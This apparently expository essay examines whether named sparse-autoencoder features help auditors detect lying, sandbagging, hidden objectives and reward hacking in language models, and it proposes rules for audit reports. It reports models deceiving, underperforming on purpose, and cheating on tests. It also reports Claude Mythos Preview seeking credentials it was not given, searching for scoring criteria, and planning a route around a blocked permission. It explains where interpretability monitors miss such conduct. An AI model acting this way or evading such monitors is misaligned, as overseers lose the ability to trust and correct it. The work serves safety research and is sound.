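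The team searched a library of a Gemma 2 model's features for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty", then checked which of the matching features were active during the lies. Feature 5665, about secrecy, was reliably active. Four others, including 14971 ("deception and betrayal") and 6442 ("deception and manipulation"), were inactive in most cases. An auditor who watched only those four would usually have seen no sign of a lie.

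The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering more than 100 features, many named for deception, dishonesty or scheming. Turning down any one deception feature, even to its minimum, did not make the model admit its faction. The same method did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing.

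One exception, a feature named "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie where it otherwise wouldn't, so at least one name was related to lying. Another, named "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies, but a search for "deception" would not have found it.

In a second task, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the answers by whether the model traded, found a trade without executing it, or refused. This time they ignored the names and compared activity across the whole dictionary, for each of two dictionaries. Plots of that activity separated trades from refusals in both.

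This contrast between named and unnamed features is weaker than it looks. The features that differed most had names such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". If the activity came from the answers, it may show only that a model making a trade writes about trades. If it came from the prompts, the prompts that led to trades may have been worded differently. The team picked out these features using the same cases they compared, and reports no test on new ones. The tasks also involved different kinds of misconduct, so the second result doesn't show that unnamed activity would have caught the lies in the game.

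The evidence from the game is also thin, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and do not report how often each feature was active. An appendix describes feature 14971 as "consistently flagged" but does not make clear whether that refers to its activity or to the keyword search.

### Wrong names, or no such feature

DeLeeuw and colleagues leave two explanations open. The names may be wrong, or the dictionaries may contain no feature for strategic lying because the model spreads that computation over many features.

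The first explanation is plausible because naming models usually work from passages of text. A feature that is active on stories about cheats and traitors will get the name "deception", which may describe those stories well but can still be useless for predicting when the model itself lies. Byrnes's distinction between watching a deception and planning one applies here.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It selected features by their effects instead of their names, steering them while a model was guarding a secret key and keeping those that switched it from hiding the key to revealing it or the reverse. Many of the resulting 112 features have names about secrets or revealing things rather than about deception. Searching feature names for "deception" can therefore miss features that control the behaviour. However,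 a feature that promotes the idea of revealing things might well change the outcome of this task without affecting other lies.

There is also evidence against the strongest form of the second explanation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained some lie detectors on the activations of Gemma-2-27B and others on the features of a sparse autoencoder for the same model. In most tests, the detectors trained on features did almost as well as those trained on activations. This suggests that the features together keep most of the information about lying, though it doesn't prove that any single feature represents it.

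Raising a single feature has sometimes made a model answer honestly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes a prompt that asks the model to forget a word. The model can't do this but says that it has. Raising feature 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, was enough to get an accurate answer, and so was raising 1M/284095, which represents internal conflicts and dilemmas. The researchers found the second feature by looking at what was active just before the answer, not by searching names. This is one prompt, but it shows that some names do predict a feature's effect on honesty.

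A feature with a good name can also fail to activate on particular lies because another feature activates instead. Kim and colleagues point out that examining each feature separately doesn't reveal this gap, since each one looks coherent by itself.

DeLeeuw and colleagues could also have missed steering effects at intermediate strengths, because they mostly report results at the two extremes. Anthropic found that strongly amplifying a feature for a forbidden action often suppressed the action. In one case, when Claude Mythos Preview was hunting for login credentials it had not received, turning up its "unsafe and risky code" feature made it stop and refuse, while turning the feature down made it pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct before stronger amplification reduced it.

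The most likely explanation is that many of the names fitted text about deception but predicted the model's own lies poorly. The study is too small to show how common this is. Whichever explanation is correct, an inactive feature named "deception" gives an auditor only very weak evidence that the model is being honest.

Wrong names affect more than lie detection. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) investigated whether a model's claims to be conscious are sincere by steering features named for deception and roleplay, which came from the same source as the Llama features above. If the names are wrong, steering those features reveals nothing about sincerity. The researchers therefore also steered them while the model answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is a sensible check, although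 repeating a misconception is different from lying.

### False alarms

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. After the main experiment, when they already knew which models were underperforming, they looked at the most active features in two of those models and in ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the model both were derived from. In the two underperforming models, these included features about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might have treated as weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

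But the ordinary model looked suspicious too. Its most active feature on the tests was named "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it hadn't explicitly refused anything. The feature was not among its top 20 on everyday requests, so it seemed specific to the tests. An auditor who saw this in a model under investigation could have accused an honest model of holding back. The team still disagreed about whether named features would have helped in the main experiment.

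Anthropic faced false alarms on a larger scale when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training. According to the model's April 2026 safety report, the company chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by comparing the model's activity on matched pairs of texts, rather than by name. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value exceeded the 99th percentile for a reference set.

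Such a threshold raises many false alarms when several features are in use. If 50 features each independently flagged one ordinary transcript in 100, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. Anthropic used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying groups. In one transcript they read, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its files for the task's scoring criteria, which it eventually found. The feature's name drew attention to the transcript, but the evidence of misconduct was the model's search for the criteria.

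### True findings with the wrong cause

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, describes a real effect that is easy to misinterpret. The study uses simulated workplace records in which some workers misuse their access, for instance to copy confidential files. A language model learns to predict normal days, and days that it predicts badly get high scores. To explain the scores, an auditor can look for features that are more active on days of misuse, but may wrongly conclude that these features represent insider behaviour.

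Angdembay distinguishes three levels of support for such a claim. A feature is associated with misuse if it is more active on days with misuse. The model depends on the feature if changing the feature changes the model's predictions. The explanation is supported only if that dependence is specific to misuse and holds up under the comparisons the auditor has declared.

The five features in the main experiment reached the second level but not the third. Removing them made the model's predictions worse on days of misuse, by 4.41 thousandths of a nat, the study's unit of prediction error. But the effect was no larger on those days than on matched normal days, and measured against a control, it was smaller. So the model did use these features, but to predict workplace activity in general. An auditor who called them "insider behaviour" and stopped after the removal test would have correctly reported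 that the model used them, but given them the wrong name.

In a second dataset, changing the comparison group of workers also replaced many of the selected features. The original five features were active on only 14 of the 73 days of misuse not used to select them, and those 14 days came from two workers. A name based on these features might therefore describe those two workers' habits rather than misuse.

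A similar ambiguity arose with Claude Mythos Preview. A safety check had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model accepted that the block was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the permission later. Features named for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan. An auditor who saw only these names might conclude that the model knew it was doing wrong and wanted to hide it. But a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences described it as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, without showing that the model thought this was wrong. Such tools can produce false descriptions, so the milder reading isn't certain either.

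In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) questions another name in the same safety report. Anthropic monitored emotion directions in the model's activity, which researchers derive from stories about characters who feel those emotions. The "desperation" direction became more active as the model kept failing at a task, and less active once it found a way to cheat. This suggests that a calmer model might cheat less. Peiris argues that the direction may instead track a situation with no good options left, which people describe in emotional language. In that case, steering the model towards calm could change its tone without reducing its cheating.

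Earlier results partly support this argument. When researchers amplified "desperation" in another Claude model, it cheated more, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Peiris offers no new experiment, and "situation" is flexible enough to fit many results. But the note usefully suggests measuring the emotion directions in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported features for those episodes but no emotion directions. If the emotion directions stayed flat while the concealment features were active, an alarm based on emotions would miss some of the most serious misconduct.

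### What named features added to investigations

The most direct way to measure the value of names is to hide a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it more often with named features than without. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a concealed goal and asked teams to discover it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors in such studies use behavioural tests and data searches as well as named features, as Wu and Che note, so the teams' success can't be credited to the names alone.

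Automated auditors have done worse on the same problem. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so a misleading name would be especially harmful if they saw it near the start.

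A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, examined an openly released model trained to deceive. It found 43 features whose activity differed between concealing and confessing answers, after a statistical correction for testing many features at once. The difference vanished when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of only the model's replies. Some of the features also reflected language patterns the model had before its deceptive training, so naming them all "concealment" would have mistaken part of the model's style for evidence that it was hiding something.

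Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses the agent was allowed at the end was right.

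With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Named features brought little benefit for any type of model. The feature tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the 50 most active features at each word, and used a language model to discard places where the features had no common theme. This filtering made the output easier to read, but it could also have removed an informative feature whose wrong name made it look out of place. General prompts may also never trigger a behaviour that depends on a particular situation.

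Names did help in one case the researchers highlight, a model with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one run out of 16 without named features and in eight with them. Features about governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Three of the other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs, so the names were not essential.

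In another case, accurate names weren't enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the given tests. The feature names included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a good clue. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for cheating.

The tool that did the most damage steered the model along a direction reassuringly named "honesty". It cut the agents' success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those instead. The direction came from comparing honest and dishonest answers, rather than from naming a state the model had already learned, but it caused the same kind of false alarm that a misnamed state can.

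The comparison doesn't show how many of the feature names were wrong, so it can't show how much an auditor would gain from better names. It suggests that an auditor should first try tests of behaviour, which take less effort, at least on language models deliberately trained to have faults. An auditor might have fewer such tests for a brain-like system that could not easily answer questions or continue a text.

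### Rules for audit reports

An audit report should give each state's number and dictionary or system version beside its name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* does this in entries such as "1M/268551 Secrecy or discreetness", where "1M" identifies the dictionary and "268551" the feature. The number lets another auditor find the same state after someone has corrected its name. The report should also include the evidence for the name, its recall and precision, and the kinds of input on which nobody has tested it.

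A name should count as a hypothesis. Wu and Che, for example, test automatic names on held-out examples, on altered prompts and with interventions. The wording of the report matters too, because "The model was planning to deceive" is a verdict and needs more evidence than the observation "Feature 14971, provisionally named 'deception and betrayal', was active".

Readers also need to know how the auditor found a state. An auditor who searched by name should also run at least one search that ignores names. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected features without using their descriptions because of the limits of automatic naming. If a search compares two groups of inputs, the auditor should choose the groups before seeing the results and disclose them in the report.

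Before reaching a verdict, the auditor should confirm the finding by intervention or by observing behaviour. An intervention should test several strengths in both directions, compare the state with others, and include harmless inputs on which the effect should be absent. The result can also depend on the choice of control. Angdembay compared removing the features with the most similar change that left them in place, using two standard measures of similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, shifting the measure in the least favourable direction, by at most 18% of the distance between the two measures, removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. The auditor should therefore choose the control in advance and report how easily another choice would change the result.

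For node 4505739, the invented evidence from earlier sections would support an entry like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Node 4505739, in the copy of the system saved on 3 March |
| Provisional name | Food that a person should not eat |
| How it came up | A search for "poison", which was its earlier name |
| Recall | About 0.89, from the 100 inputs that activated it |
| Precision | Unknown, because nobody counted the spoiled food on which it was inactive |
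| Interventions | Switching it on made the system throw food away, and switching it off made it serve poisoned food, far more often than with a random node (figures in the evidence record) |
| Not tested | Situations in which the system itself considers poisoning someone |
| Finding | The node helps to protect people in household scenes |
| Verdict on whether the system would poison someone | None yet |
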